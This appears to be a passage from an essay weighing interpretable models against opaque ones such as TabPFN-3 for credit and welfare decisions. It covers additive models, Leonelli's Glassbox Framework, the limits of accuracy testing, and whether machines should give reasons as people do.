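Logistic regression adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability, so a person can read the model. CatBoost combines many decision trees. TabPFN-3 is a tabular foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge number of tables that predicts new cases when given a bank's past ones as input. According to its technical report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), such models have replaced boosted trees like CatBoost as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks.

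TabPFN-3 would rank about five more pairs of borrowers correctly out of every 100 than logistic regression would. That could matter to applicants as well as to the bank, since a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid.

Opaque models also did better in a wider comparison. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces a leaderboard from October 2026 that ranks 41 methods on 142 datasets. The three linear models came 37th, 38th and last.

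But linear models are only the simplest readable option, and neither comparison included an additive model. An additive model uses a separate curve for each feature to convert its value into points, then adds up the points. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features, like the 30 points in the bank's formula. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found no consistent winner between the two. Its search ended in November 2024, and most of the networks were basic, so the review does not establish how additive models compare with TabPFN-3.

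The gap depends heavily on the data. In one of six tests in *BAM* (Koike, 2026), a linear model predicted bicycle rentals with a typical error of 142. An additive model with single features reduced the error to 100, and one with pairs of features reduced it to 49. On diabetes data, the extra complexity made almost no difference: the linear model had an AUC of 0.825 and the best additive model 0.832. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also reports that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features.

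An additive model may also be readable only in theory. Koike found that the usual programs draw curves and maps too jagged for practitioners to compare with what they know about the subject. Koike's own model allows only 15 terms, each a single smooth hill or valley on a map of two features. Its error on the bicycle data was 66, so making the model easier to check reduced its accuracy somewhat there.

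A bank therefore has to measure the gap on its own data. Rudin suggests two laws that would encourage this. The stricter one would ban an opaque model for certain important decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker one would require any organisation introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker law seems easier to defend, because it allows for cases where the gap is real.

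### Readable parts for language models

Rudin's argument depends on inputs having a clear meaning. A column called "income" means the same thing for every applicant, but what a word in a letter means depends on the words around it. This helps explain why a simple model often cannot replace a language model, as Leonelli concedes.

A readable model can still do some narrow tasks with text. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022) describes Aug-GAM, an additive model that scores short phrases and uses a language model only during training. It classified texts 4 to 6 per cent less accurately than BERT, a small language model of the time. Aug-GAM could also handle the easy texts and pass the difficult ones to an opaque model, but people with difficult cases would then get the least readable decisions.

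Leonelli proposes dividing the work differently in the Glassbox Framework, which is meant for decisions such as who qualifies for a welfare benefit. A language model reads the applicant's file, but a Bayesian network makes the assessment. This network is a diagram of named conditions, with arrows and probabilities showing how each condition depends on others. Experts and legal authorities would draw the diagram in advance, based on the law.

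In Leonelli's example, the language model classifies an applicant as unemployed but gives an uncertain result for whether she has a regular income. The diagram links these two conditions, and the network flags a conflict. The program then runs the language model again on the evidence about income, such as bank statements and freelance contracts. The second reading finds no regular income, and the network gives a 0.87 probability that she is eligible. The applicant can see each condition and challenge any of them, such as the 18 months of contributions on her record.

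The network would treat the language model's readings as uncertain evidence. Suppose 30 per cent of comparable applicants have a regular income, and the language model is four times as likely to report a regular income for applicants who have one as for those who don't. Such a report would raise the odds that an applicant has a regular income from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 63 per cent. If the network treated the report as certain, the probability would be 100 per cent.

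This resembles the concept bottleneck described earlier, but the network can also detect when the concepts contradict one another. It has the same weakness, since the network cannot make up for anything the language model misses in the file. Leonelli has not built the system and lists several unsolved problems, including how to turn a language model's word probabilities into the ratios the network needs. People might also trust an official-looking record of a badly drawn diagram more than they should.

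### Relying on a tested model

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often has to work without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because experience had shown that it worked. On this view, a hospital should care more about whether careful trials confirm a diagnostic model's accuracy than about whether anyone can explain the model.

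Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that people usually want an interpretable model as a means to some other goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there are often other ways to achieve that goal. An inspector can compare approval rates for men and women, for example, without interpreting the model. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) hold that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's results if there is good evidence that the system is reliable, including its past successes and failures. They add that this does not by itself justify acting on the results, since ethical questions remain.

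Hatherley and colleagues accept part of this argument even though they defend explainers. They note that information about a system's reliability can help users justify accepting or overriding its output.

### What a test can miss

A good overall result can hide mistakes about a small group. Suppose a bank tests its model on 10,000 past applications, of which 30 came from refugees. If the model is wrong about all 30, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if it is right about all 30, the bank has learned little, because a model that is wrong about 9.5 per cent of refugees would still get all 30 right about one time in 20 (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05).

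Conditions can also change after testing, as they did for the COVID-19 networks that performed much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. Rudin describes another network that had learned to use the word "portable" on chest X-rays, a label for the type of machine. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company's secret model, which rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding their cars covered in ash.

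What a test measures and who runs it both matter. TabPFN-3 had the best AUC in the credit comparison, but it underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets. That might not matter to a bank that only ranks applicants, but a bank that used the model's estimates to decide how much money to hold against losses could hold too little. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that the developers' paper on an earlier version, TabPFN v2, had made it look better than independent research now supports. In one independent benchmark, TabPFN v2 performed poorly when the input features changed.

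Accuracy tests also cannot detect when a model reaches the right answer on forbidden grounds. Suppose a model refuses a woman a loan because of her ethnicity, and she would have missed her repayments. The test counts the refusal as correct. Separate tests for discrimination might expose the rule, but only if someone thinks of the right comparison. An inspector could find a forbidden factor in an interpretable model without suspecting it first, although an innocent-looking factor such as a postcode could still stand in for ethnicity.

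### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demands for transparent AI may overestimate how transparent humans are. Nobody asks a loan officer to describe their brain activity, and people often give false reasons for their own choices, as the stocking experiment illustrated. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm should only have to give the kind of reasons we accept from people.

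One reply is that we can question people. An applicant's lawyer can ask the loan officer whether they would have lent to a man with the same income, and can point out contradictions in the answers. This is an advantage in a hearing, but testing the model gives a more reliable answer to this particular question. The bank can change the sex on the application and see whether the model's decision changes, whereas the officer can only guess what they would have done.

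People can also be responsible for what they decide. An officer who lies about a refusal may lose their job, so they have a reason to be careful and honest. Punishing a model would achieve nothing. The bank can take responsibility in the model's place, but only if the law doesn't let it blame its software.

Finally, we can compare an officer's reasons with their record. If they say they refuse everyone with high debt, their old files will show whether that is true. The same check works better on a model, because an inspector can give it thousands of invented cases. But the inspector needs access, which the owner of a secret model may refuse.

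The comparison with people therefore supports asking for checkable reasons whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The need is greater with machines because a bank's model may decide every application the bank receives, so one bad rule can harm far more people than one prejudiced officer could.

### The three routes compared

An interpretable model has a further advantage for operators, who often have information that the model lacks. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and know to allow for it. An explainer that lists only the factors the model used might not draw attention to a missing one, and an accuracy figure would not reveal it.

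An interpretable model still needs testing, since a rule that everyone can read may predict badly. Explainers need testing too, because the bank has to check their explanations against the model itself.

| | Interpretable model | Opaque model with an explainer | Opaque model with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The facts that the model uses and those it leaves out | A clue to a possible mistake, useful if it is quick to check | How often the model is right about similar cases, but not whether it is right this time |
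| Auditor | The whole rule, including parts that nobody thought to test | Ideas about what to test | Error rates and differences between groups, under the conditions tested |
| Affected person | The actual grounds for the decision, which she can check and dispute | A possible reason or a change to try, reliable only if someone has checked it on the model | Evidence that the model usually works, but no reason for her own result |
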